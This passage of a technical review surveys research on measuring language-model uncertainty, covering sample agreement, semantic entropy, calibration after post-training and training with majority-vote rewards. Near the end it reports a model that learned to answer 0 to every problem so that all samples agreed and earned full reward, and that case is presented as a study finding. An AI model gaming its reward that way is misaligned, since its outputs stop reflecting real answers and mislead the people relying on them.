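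The tests of PROBAR used OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, another language model as the judge, and ten samples per question. The tasks were Abg-COQA, where questions about a passage may have more than one reading; 1,070 ambiguous trivia questions from AmbigQA; and predicting the next word of a text. PROBAR had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in every comparison except the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA. In that case, the samples differed mostly in wording, so there were few different meanings to misinterpret.

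Ilia and Aziz clustered the answers to 50 ambiguous Abg-COQA questions by hand to test whether semantic entropy had done badly only because the automatic clustering was poor. Even with human clustering, semantic entropy did worse than PROBAR with its automatic judge. Better clustering would not solve the problem, because answers to different readings of a question have different meanings.

PROBAR also did better on unambiguous questions, and Ilia and Aziz think this is because it can detect confident errors. But PROBAR measures more than the answering model's uncertainty. The judge in the Abg-COQA tests was a newer, instruction-tuned Mistral model, and it could check each answer against the passage, whereas on trivia questions a judge has to rely on its own knowledge. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking a second, more capable model whether the answer is right.

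*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that when a question has several valid answers, uncertainty scores rise even for correct responses, which makes them harder to distinguish from wrong ones. When a question is ambiguous, the scores can be too low, because the model may settle on one reading and answer it consistently. Asking some of the models to state their confidence in words revealed the ambiguity better than comparing samples did.

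An earlier study, *MAQA* (2024), found a similar contrast. AUROC was lower on questions with several answers than on questions with one. The drop was much larger on the study's own world-knowledge questions, which ask for several answers, than on AmbigQA. The researchers attribute the difference to AmbigQA's questions, most of which are ambiguous but still call for a single answer.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examines questions that have more than one valid answer. For example, the number of levels in a game can be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops increasing. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a question is ambiguous. Adding its output to the uncertainty scores predicted errors better than the scores alone, even when all the scores were combined. It also helped with models fine-tuned to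 represent several plausible answers. The classifier therefore provides information about the question that the spread of the answers doesn't contain.

*Entropy Is Not Enough* (2025) introduces two question sets for which the true probability of each answer is known, so researchers can compare a model's distribution of answers with the correct one. Existing uncertainty scores worked well when each question had one right answer, but performed close to random when the questions were ambiguous. A simple case shows why. If two answers to a question are each correct half the time, a model that has learned this perfectly gives each a probability of 50%, with an entropy of 0.69. A model guessing evenly between a right answer and a wrong one has the same entropy.

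Benchmarks such as TriviaQA and SciQ mostly avoid this problem because their questions have one accepted answer. Everyday questions are often less precise, so AUROCs from these benchmarks probably overstate how well the scores detect errors in ordinary use. If a model lost diversity and always picked the same reading of an ambiguous question, it would trigger fewer false alarms, but varied answers would no longer show users that the question had another reading.

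### The clustering critique

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that these failures have a common cause. Unsupervised clustering sorts data into groups without labels to show what the groups should be. A researcher can measure how tight and well separated the groups are, but not whether they correspond to anything real. Semantic entropy similarly groups answers by meaning and measures how concentrated the answers are, without information about which group is right.

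They extend the argument to methods that don't form explicit clusters. Graph-based scores, which resemble the network count that McCabe and colleagues use, amount to spectral clustering. P(True) involves only one answer, but they argue that it tests whether the answer falls in a high-confidence region of the model's internal activations. As evidence, they plot the activations and show that those for high and low scores form separate groups. This part of the argument is weaker, because activations would probably separate this way for almost any yes-or-no judgment, including an accurate one. They exclude token entropy, ensembles of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on correct and incorrect answers from the argument.

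Chen and colleagues also show that the questions rated most uncertain differ from score to score. Using Qwen2.5 32B on QASC, a set of science questions, they listed the most uncertain questions according to each score. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair of lists, which is the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last row gives the expected value for two random lists.

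| Scores compared | Most uncertain 10% | Most uncertain 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Semantic entropy and the graph-based score | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Graph-based score and P(True) | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Two random lists | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Semantic entropy and P(True) agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. This may be partly because the model gave the same answer in every sample for most questions. Those questions would all have zero semantic entropy, leaving no principled way to choose which of them belong in the top 30%.

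Chen and colleagues consider two objections that bear on agreement. One is that uncertainty scores are supposed to measure what a model believes, so a score that reports high confidence in a false belief is working correctly, and the fault lies in the model. They accept that such a score is useful for research but argue that a safety measure has to separate right answers from wrong ones. They add that researchers already judge the scores by this standard whenever they report an AUROC. Both views can be right for different uses. Someone testing a model's honesty needs to know what it would normally say, even if that is false, while a doctor checking a dose needs to know whether the dose is correct.

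Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that consistency is a good enough proxy for correctness, given its high AUROCs on standard benchmarks. They reply that easy cases dominate these averages, and that the correlation fails on confident errors, where it matters most. They would rather measure how many errors a score catches while flagging fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. Agreement would catch no self-consistent errors on this measure, because these errors have the highest possible agreement and any threshold that flags them also flags every other answer.

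This is a strong argument against using agreement as the only safeguard, but agreement is still useful. An AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions means that low agreement identifies many errors without an answer key. A user who rechecks the answers with low agreement will find more mistakes than one who rechecks the same number at random. Calling the method clustering doesn't change this, because researchers can test whether clusters correspond to correctness.

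Commercial models provide some evidence of this correspondence too. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, and asked four OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1. Answers that a model gave more often were more likely to be right. The match was closest for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, where the frequency of an answer roughly equalled its accuracy. Extensive post-training therefore doesn't always destroy the link between agreement and accuracy, though we can't tell from models from 2024 how well it holds in later ones.

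How well agreement detects a particular model's errors depends largely on what share of them are self-consistent. AUROC is an average over pairs of right and wrong answers, so if the right answers stay the same, the AUROC for a mix of errors is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind. Tan and colleagues' figures are 0.46 for self-consistent errors and 0.88 for other errors. The combined AUROC would then be 0.84 if a tenth of the errors were self-consistent, 0.67 if half were, and 0.54 if four-fifths were. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore differ greatly in how many of their mistakes repeated sampling would reveal.

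## Comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions

Errors that a model repeats in every sample may come from pre-training or from post-training. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can help identify which, because both had the same pre-training.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 such tests to check their theory. It predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, but it gives no reason to expect the same of post-trained models. The researchers tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. (Their text calls the Google models Gemini, but their list of models contains only Gemma.) The questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA, SimpleQA and OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition-level maths problems.

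Each prompt began with five example questions answered in the style wanted from the model: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for maths only, a chain of thought followed by an answer. For every question, 50 samples were drawn at temperature 1 and grouped by final answer. A program could compare short mathematical answers directly. For the rest, Qwen3 14B extracted the core answer from each reply, and on the trivia and factual questions it also judged which answers matched.

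They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of expected calibration error, which averages over nearby confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins. An error of 0.02 means that confidence and accuracy differ by about 2 percentage points on average.

Nearly all the base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with model size, but size made no clear difference here. A small model can get most questions wrong and still be calibrated, as long as its samples disagree most of the time.

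Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The table gives calibration errors for three Qwen3 models on the competition problems. Each cell in the first two columns has one value for one-word answers and one for full sentences, and each cell in the last column has one value for each version of the model. The lower value comes first in each cell.

| Model | Base, answering directly | Post-trained, answering directly | Chain of thought, base and post-trained |
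|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.017, 0.018 | 0.49, 0.94 | 0.10, 0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017, 0.031 | 0.51, 0.95 | 0.13, 0.20 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.024, 0.030 | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.15, 0.20 |

The errors of about 0.95 look suspicious. To score that badly, a model has to give the same answer in almost every sample and be wrong on almost every question. This could happen if the program that extracts the answers misreads them in the same way each time. An error of about 0.5 is more believable for a model that has to guess the answer to a competition problem without working through it.

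Ministral 8B, a post-trained model from Mistral, was better calibrated on the same problems. Its errors in the three styles were 0.017, 0.020 and 0.138, the first two as low as a base model's. The larger Mistral Large had errors of 0.19, 0.19 and 0.31.

Accuracy also limits how large the calibration error can be. If a model always gives the same answer to each question and is right on 95% of them, its confidence is 100% and its calibration error is only 0.05. So a model can lose all variety in its answers to easy questions and still appear well calibrated. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error among the overconfident models.

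### Results by training method

A base model and its post-trained version usually differ by several stages of training, so comparing them doesn't show which stage made agreement a worse measure of uncertainty. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared the base model Mistral 7B with two Zephyr models trained from it, one with supervised fine-tuning alone and the other with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

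With full-sentence answers, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This fits the theory, but the result comes from a single series of models and one DPO recipe, so it doesn't show that DPO always has this effect or that SFT never does.

These experiments measure calibration and not ranking, so they don't show whether agreement could still pick out the overconfident models' errors.

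### Answers after a chain of thought

Even base models were poorly calibrated when they answered maths problems with chain-of-thought reasoning, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. Suppose 20 of a model's 50 solutions to a problem reach the right answer and the other 30 reach many different wrong ones. Agreement is 40%, but the most common answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues found this was typical on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak lead. This is also why Wang and colleagues could raise accuracy by choosing the most common answer.

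When they reasoned before answering, the post-trained models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder competition problems. The same level of agreement after a chain of thought can therefore understate accuracy on one set of problems and overstate it on another.

According to the theory, base models are miscalibrated because they cannot predict their own final answers before working through the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained small add-ons to predict each model's final answers and measured how far the predictions were from the model's actual answer distribution.

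Across the five models and three answer styles, larger prediction gaps went with larger calibration errors. The large gaps occurred in the chain-of-thought answers and in the smallest model's full-sentence answers. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the evidence is only 15 points from one dataset. Most of the contrast also comes from the chain-of-thought answers, so something else about those answers could explain the correlation.

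### Questions on which every sample agrees

Agreement can't rank questions on which every sample agrees. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measures how often this happens using the single-cluster rate, the share of questions for which all samples (ten in the main tests) fall into one cluster. This Liu is not the author of the convergence proof for semantic entropy.

The comparisons below use the first 200 questions from TruthfulQA, with ten samples per question at temperature 1, and group replies by how many pairs of adjacent letters they share. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, for which the calibration theory does not guarantee calibration.

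| Model | Training | Single-cluster rate | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| | Post-trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B and Zephyr | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| | SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| | SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The number of questions with a single cluster rose from 2 in the base version of Qwen3 to 57 in the post-trained version. Liu also tested two other post-trained models and found single-cluster rates of 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B Instruct.

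Liu concludes from the Zephyr series that DPO is the main cause and that SFT largely preserves diversity. The evidence for this is weak, since the rates of 1.5% and 4.0% correspond to 3 and 8 questions out of 200. The average number of clusters also fell by about 0.6 during both SFT and DPO, so by that measure the two stages contributed about equally.

Tülu 3 counts against a general rule that DPO reduces diversity. Its average number of clusters rose between the SFT model and the final one, ending close to the base model's. Liu's only support for treating the series as a second case of DPO reducing diversity is one question whose answers fell into a single cluster. The final model had also gone through RLVR, so the comparison doesn't isolate DPO. For Qwen3, where the change was largest, no SFT-only version is public.

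The two studies of Zephyr together fit the theoretical prediction that overconfidence appears before the samples become identical. DPO clearly damaged calibration in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, yet Liu found that the DPO model's samples still formed more than one cluster on 96% of questions. The comparison is loose because the studies used different questions and slightly different versions of the Zephyr models.

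Changing the sampling settings did not restore the variety in Qwen3's answers. Nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 0.9 raised its single-cluster rate from 28.5% to 33.5%, as expected, because it removes rare tokens. In a smaller test with 50 questions and five samples each, the rate fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. Higher temperatures therefore help, but on many questions the alternatives are still too improbable to appear.

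### What counts as one cluster

The single-cluster rate depends heavily on the rule for matching replies. Liu reports a rate across all 790 questions of 40% under the letter-pair rule and 79% under a rule that compares embeddings.

The letter-pair rule measures wording more than meaning. Two replies match if the Jaccard similarity between their sets of adjacent character pairs is at least 0.4. "The Titanic sank in 1912" and "The Titanic sank in 1913" score about 0.91, so the rule puts them in the same cluster despite the different years. "1912" and "It went down in April 1912" give the same year but score only about 0.13, so the rule separates them.

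Two-way entailment, the standard rule for semantic entropy, gives a lower rate than the letter-pair rule, which Liu calls the most conservative because it gives a lower rate than embeddings do. On the 200 questions where the letter-pair rule put 28.5% of Qwen3's answers in a single cluster, three entailment classifiers of different sizes put 6% to 9% there.

Entailment probably underestimates how often the answers agree, because it separates replies that give the same answer with different supporting details. The embedding rule probably overestimates agreement. Liu took 30 questions that the embedding rule had assigned a single cluster and checked whether the replies in each pair entailed each other. Only 19% of pairs passed, compared with 9% of pairs from questions with several clusters. People would need to read and sort the replies by hand to find out how many are equivalent.

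The paper also contains contradictory figures for the letter-pair rule. Raising the similarity required for a match can only split clusters, so it should lower the single-cluster rate. In one passage the rate falls as expected, from 59% at a threshold of 0.2 to about 29% at 0.6, but in another it rises from 28% at 0.3 to 55% at 0.5.

Two tests with longer answers also seem to disagree, but they used different models and different clustering rules, so neither result confirms or refutes the other. Liu tested Qwen3 14B on 50 questions under the letter-pair rule, and the single-cluster rate fell from 32% to 10% and then 8% as the answer limit rose from 40 to 100 and then 200 tokens. In the other test, Mistral 7B Instruct wrote up to 200 tokens on each of 200 questions, and 33.5% of the questions had a single cluster under the embedding rule. Under that rule, 78% of this model's shorter answers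 to 50 questions had a single cluster. Under the letter-pair rule, the same model had a rate of 1.0%.

Liu compares the 33.5% with the base model's 0%, but the base-model rates were measured with the letter-pair rule. No base model was tested under the embedding rule, so we can't tell how much of the 33.5% comes from post-training. The same applies to the 58% rate that Mistral 7B Instruct had under the embedding rule on WebQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

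The fall from 32% to 8% also has more than one possible cause. Longer replies have more room for different wording, which the letter-pair rule counts as disagreement, but they may also differ in substance. Liu says five questions kept a single cluster at all three lengths, but 8% of 50 questions is only four.

The models in these tests were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and were compressed to 4 bits per parameter so they could run on a desktop computer. Liu checked whether the compression mattered by comparing 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Mistral 7B Instruct on 30 questions. Both versions had a single-cluster rate of 6.7% at a letter-pair threshold of 0.7, but at a threshold of 0.6 the rates were 63.3% and 26.7%, respectively.

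The 63.3% is also hard to reconcile with the same model's 1.0% at a threshold of 0.4. A stricter threshold can't produce more single clusters from the same replies, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. Comparisons within one test, such as the one between the two versions of Qwen3, are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between tests. Both versions were compressed in the same way, so compression probably didn't cause the difference between them.

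### Detecting errors when the samples agree

Liu reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on questions whose sampled answers all fall into one cluster. This is true by definition, because semantic entropy is zero for every such question. The useful result is the number of these questions.

On the remaining questions, where the samples did differ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.572, so identical samples explain only part of its poor performance on TruthfulQA. A model may vary its replies to a question it gets right and repeat a common misconception with small changes on another. Measuring the AUROC for the base model on the same questions would show how much of the weakness existed before post-training.

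Token entropy did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.603 on single-cluster questions and 0.599 on all 790 questions. On all 790, semantic entropy under the letter-pair rule scored 0.548, and a version of SelfCheckGPT based on embeddings scored 0.588.

These differences are small, and the labels behind them are imperfect. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model graded the answers, and its grades matched the reference answers in 77% of the cases Liu checked. Token entropy also helped identify errors in only some subjects. In half of the 24 categories Liu analysed, wrong answers tended to have lower token entropy than right ones.

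On GSM8K, token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.724. But answer length alone reached 0.849, and adding token entropy to it improved the result by only 0.002. Harder problems lead to longer solutions, so token entropy may have reflected difficulty that a word count would also measure.

Liu argues that token entropy keeps some of its value because preference training reduces the differences between samples much more than the uncertainty within each one. Results from the Zephyr series don't support this explanation. Average token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so the final model kept 66% of it, while semantic entropy fell from 2.170 to 1.897, so the final model kept 87%. The comparison isn't exact, because semantic entropy can't exceed 2.30 with ten samples and the base model was already near that ceiling, so some of its variety may have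 gone unmeasured.

### The branching factor

Another way to measure the change is to ask how many ways the model could plausibly continue at each step. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, call this the branching factor. They picture all the replies a model could write as a tree that divides at every token. If $H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)$ is the entropy of whole replies of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the branching factor is

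$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right).$$

The branching factor is the number of equally likely branches per token that would give a regular tree the same total entropy as the model's possible replies. A model that always chooses between three equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 3, and one that never varies has a factor of 1. The measure is closely related to token entropy, but it is averaged over sampled replies and converted from nats into a number of choices.

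Yang and colleagues estimated entropy from 50 samples per prompt, because it can't be summed over every reply a model could write. For short replies, they averaged the entropy across token positions. For long ones, they averaged the negative log-probability of the tokens the model chose, which takes less compute. They cite a theorem that the two averages converge as replies get longer, and they checked this on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

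One study compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks including multiple-choice questions, news writing and stories. Post-training typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five. The largest differences were at the start of the reply, where it fell from 12 to 1.2 in one case. A branching factor of 1.2 corresponds roughly to one token having a 95% chance and a single alternative having the other 5%.

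Small differences per token compound over a reply. Ten tokens with a branching factor of 3 allow the equivalent of 59,049 equally likely texts, while a branching factor of 1.2 allows about six. This helps explain why changing the sampling settings has little effect on post-trained models, since a cutoff has few alternatives to remove.

The branching factor also tended to fall as the reply went on, in both base and post-trained models. Yang and colleagues attribute this mostly to the text already written, which narrows what can follow. They could raise it again by inserting unexpected text. Long replies can therefore become more predictable towards the end without any change in training.

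The main limitation of using the branching factor to study agreement is that it counts differences in wording as well as differences in answers. A post-trained model that begins nearly every reply with the same polite phrase has a very low branching factor at the start, even if it goes on to give different answers. The experiments also used nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 0.9. Whenever the top token has a probability of at least 90%, the cutoff removes all other tokens and the step counts as having no alternatives, although some of those tokens would have appeared in 50 samples drawn without the cutoff.

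### Whether base models only look more varied

Some of the variety in a base model's replies may come from uncertainty about the task, since the model may not respond to a question with an answer at all. If post-training only taught it to answer in a standard form, its replies would become more alike even though the range of answers stayed the same.

Liu's figures for base models suggest that this matters for the letter-pair rule. If ten replies form 9.26 clusters on average, the largest cluster contains at most 1.74 replies on average, which puts average agreement at about 17% or less. That is surprisingly low for a 14-billion-parameter model, even on TruthfulQA. In Kuhn and colleagues' trivia test, ten answers from the base model OPT had fewer than four meanings on average, even when the model was wrong. Liu read some of the base model's replies and describes them as factually meaningful,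 not random text. But meaningful replies can still differ mainly in how they are written or in what follows the answer.

Results with the branching factor support the same conclusion. When Yang and colleagues started a base model's reply with words typical of a post-trained model, such as "Sure", its branching factor dropped quickly. They conclude that post-training mostly steers the model onto low-branching paths that already existed in the base model. If a few words can produce much of the effect, much of the gap at the start of a reply reflects the base model's uncertainty about what kind of text to write.

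Format can't explain the whole effect, however. In the Zephyr series, DPO reduced the number of clusters even though the SFT model had already learned to follow instructions. This comparison is fairer than one with a base model, though the drop was small.

The best evidence against the format explanation comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who showed every model five examples in the right style and compared only the answers extracted from the replies. If their base models had often rambled, the stray replies would have lowered agreement below accuracy without changing the most common answer much. Instead, agreement closely matched accuracy for direct answers, so the remaining variety helped show which answers were likely to be right. Many of the post-trained models, which saw examples in the same style, were overconfident.

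Format therefore probably accounts for much of the difference in clusters and branching factors, but for little of the difference in calibration. To measure how much post-training reduces the variety of answers, a researcher should give the base model a few examples, cut off whatever it writes after the answer, and group the answers by meaning. For Qwen3, the gap between single-cluster rates might then be smaller than the one between 1.0% and 28.5%.

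### How far the results reach

Post-training made answers more alike in most of these comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. The final Tülu 3 model's answers were about as varied as its base model's by Liu's measure, while Qwen3 lost most of its clusters. Liu suggests that the training recipe explains much of the difference between models, since Tülu 3 used preference data from several domains, with a correction for length, and added RLVR. But Tülu 3 and Zephyr started from different base models, so comparing them doesn't show which factor caused the difference. Olmo 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its models were trained in several ways from one base model.

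Nearly all of the evidence comes from open models, because the comparison requires both versions and developers of commercial models rarely release the base version. Outside researchers can measure how much a commercial model's answers vary and how often they are right, but not how much they varied before post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the widest range of models, but on only four question sets, all with short final answers.

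## Experiments that reward agreement itself

Comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions do not show why agreement rose. Researchers can test the link between agreement and accuracy more directly by rewarding a model only for agreement. They use RLVR without an answer key. A program finds the most common answer among the model's samples, treats it as correct, and rewards every sample that matches it. Zuo and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a way to improve a model on questions that come without answers. The mean reward equals the mean agreement, so these experiments show what happens to accuracy when training increases agreement.

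### One update

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, describe the usual procedure. The model answers a question $K$ times, and each reply gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compares each reward $r^k$ with the others for the same question:

$$\hat{A}^k=\frac{r^k-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

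Replies with a positive advantage $\hat{A}^k$ become more probable, and replies with a negative one become less probable.

Suppose seven of ten replies say that the Titanic sank in 1912, two say 1913 and one says 1911. The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each reply that says 1912 has an advantage of 0.65 and each other reply has −1.53. If the seven replies had said 1913 instead, the advantages would be the same and the update would make the wrong year more likely. If all ten replies agree, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model, so training can't correct an error once the model repeats it in every sample.

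### Two possible answers

The long-run effect is easiest to see when a question has only two possible answers. Let $p$ be the probability of the right one, and suppose that each update uses three samples. Unanimous groups change nothing, so only splits of two to one count. If $p$ is 0.6, the right answer wins such a split in 43% of updates and loses it in 29%, so on average it gains. If $p$ is 0.4, the two figures swap and it loses ground. For three samples, the general formula that Yang, Bian and colleagues derive reduces to

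$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\sqrt{2}\,\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2(2p-1),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The last factor is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. They prove that the direction is the same for any larger odd number of samples. On average, a right answer that starts above 50% rises towards certainty, and one that starts below 50% disappears.

Agreement can therefore rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time on half of its questions and 20% on the other half. Its single replies are right 55% of the time, and its agreement averages 85%. After enough training, it is always right on the first half and always wrong on the second, so agreement rises to 100% and accuracy falls to 50%.

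The 50% threshold applies only when there is a single wrong answer. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that if each answer has its own logit, training on average raises the probability of the most probable answer relative to every other answer. A right answer with a probability of 30% can therefore still become dominant if each wrong answer is less probable than that. Neither analysis includes a KL penalty, which in the theory of preference training keeps some probability on every answer.

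### Gains in accuracy

Rewarding agreement often improves accuracy. Yang, Bian and colleagues trained four models on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and tested them on seven benchmarks in maths, programming and science. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Before training | Rewarded for matching the majority | Rewarded for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
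| Qwen2.5 3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.1% |

For the two smaller models, majority rewards worked as well as an answer key. Majority rewards also improved average accuracy in seven of eight tests on models that take images as input. In the eighth, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell from 51.9% to 48.0%.

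The gap is much wider on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on the test questions themselves. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, its accuracy was 7.5% before training, 22.1% after training with majority rewards and 62.7% after training with correct answers. On the easier MATH-500 set, the three figures were 59.1%, 80.4% and 90.8%. (The runs with correct answers are not a fair test of reasoning, because the model received feedback based on the answers to the questions in the test.)

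In the AIME runs, agreement rose much faster with majority rewards than with rewards for correct answers, and it soon reached its upper limit. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125. If agreement ended close to 100%, the model was about 78 percentage points overconfident on these questions, even though its accuracy had nearly tripled.

### From gains to collapse

Longer training can reverse the gains. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites work by Shafayat and colleagues (2025) in which rewarding the majority answer helped at first, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. In the extreme case, the model gave the same answer to every problem.

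Yang, Bian and colleagues observed a similar collapse in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. By the end of training, models rewarded for matching their own majority scored about 22 points lower on MATH-500 than models rewarded for matching the majority of a second model. The gap is less than 5 points in the published benchmark results, so those scores probably come from before the collapse. A developer can avoid the collapse by stopping early, but needs some questions with known answers to decide when to stop, because someone judging by agreement alone would choose the last version of the model.

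In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 1,024 problems each, treating the majority answer among 16 samples as correct. Qwen2.5 3B improved on science problems for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. They examined its replies to two unrelated problems at step 846. The model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and correctly derived the formula $\tau_0/k$ for the maximum speed of a wheel, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both problems. Because all the samples for each problem gave 0, every reply earned the full reward.

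Agreement and semantic entropy, computed on the final answers, would indicate complete certainty for both replies. Comparing answers across questions would reveal the problem, because a question about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel are unlikely to have the same answer. The model could still solve these problems, since its reasoning contained the right results, but it had learned to finish with an answer that all its samples could share.

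In Rahman and colleagues' main experiments, only models with extra mathematical pre-training improved and stayed stable when trained with majority rewards. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct did not benefit from these rewards, but its base version did after further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. When the fine-tuning examples contained only final solutions, majority rewards failed even with the extra pre-training.

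### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Analyzing one question at a time makes it hard to explain why majority rewards work so well early on. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the effect of a wrong vote depends on the other questions in the batch, because all questions share the model's parameters and each update combines the effects of many questions. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

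A wrong majority answer pushes the parameters in a different direction from the right answer. The combined effect of these errors depends on whether they point the same way. Suppose the majority is wrong on 77 of the 256 questions in a batch. The errors add up to 77 times the size of one error if they all point in the same direction, but only about $\sqrt{77}$, or nine, times that size if they are unrelated, like the steps of a random walk. The useful part of the update is common to many questions and grows in proportion to batch size, so unrelated errors become small beside it.

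Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the same samples to calculate the updates that majority rewards and correct-answer rewards would produce. They compared the updates' directions by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Even two updates based on correct answers had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84 when they came from different questions. After correcting for this variation, the estimated cosine between the majority update and the correct-answer update was about 1 for every model.

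They also introduced errors on purpose, and errors with a shared bias did far more damage than the same number of unrelated ones. Reversing a random 20% of the rewards for Qwen3 1.7B left the direction of the update intact. When they instead reversed 20% by picking the longest right replies and the shortest wrong ones, the update's cosine with the correct direction fell to 0.29. Reversing 31% this way lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

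The comparison of directions leaves out questions on which the replies were all right or all wrong, which was 92 of the 256 in the main batch for Qwen3 4B. If all the replies are right, neither reward has any effect. But if they are all wrong and differ from one another, a reward for correct answers has no effect, while a majority reward still strengthens one of the wrong answers. The measured cosine therefore excludes some of the cases where majority rewards can do the most harm.

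To see the effects over time, Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of the base version of Qwen3 4B on the same questions, one with each reward. After 20 steps, they tested both on MATH-500.

| | Majority reward | Correct-answer reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy of a single reply | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Gain in accuracy of the most common of 64 replies | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

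Most of the gain from majority rewards thus came from the model giving its most common answer more often, not from that answer improving. The answer did improve on some problems, however. The base model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems, and after training with majority rewards, the model's most common answer was right on 13 of them. Resampling an unchanged model would have produced only about a third as many changes. Almost none of these problems were in the training data, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

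Overconfidence, measured as the gap between mean agreement and the accuracy of single replies, grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the run with majority rewards but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 in the run with correct-answer rewards. Accuracy on the training questions was indistinguishable between the runs for the first 15 steps, so a developer watching only accuracy would have missed the difference.

Wilson and colleagues' findings don't rule out a later collapse. Their training runs lasted about 20 steps, whereas the collapse in Qwen2.5 3B came after 500. They also found that errors from successive updates were somewhat related and accumulated slightly faster than in a random walk. They expect majority rewards to fail where many questions share a kind of error, as with common misconceptions.

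### When a wrong answer locks in

On a single question, the first few votes can decide which answer wins. If two answers start with similar probabilities, random sampling may put either one ahead, and each update then makes the leader more likely to win the next vote. Hwang and colleagues derived a formula for the chance that the answer that starts in second place wins. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own logit, this chance depends on the initial gap between the two logits and on the random variation that accumulates from the votes. The second answer wins 31% of the time if the gap is half a standard deviation of that variation, and 2% if the gap is two standard deviations. Smaller training steps reduce the variation, so they favour the answer that leads at the start.

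In a real network, however, an update to one answer also shifts the logits of the others. Weakening a third answer, for instance, may lower the logit of one of the two leading answers more than the other. The simple formula leaves out this effect, and it predicted the experimental outcomes badly.

Hwang and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, they chose 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and had the model answer each with a single letter. In more than 8,000 runs, they trained on one question at a time until one letter reached a probability of 95%. In separate tests with several questions at once, they continued training for 300 steps, and the answer did not change afterwards for any of the 1,792 questions on which the model had settled.

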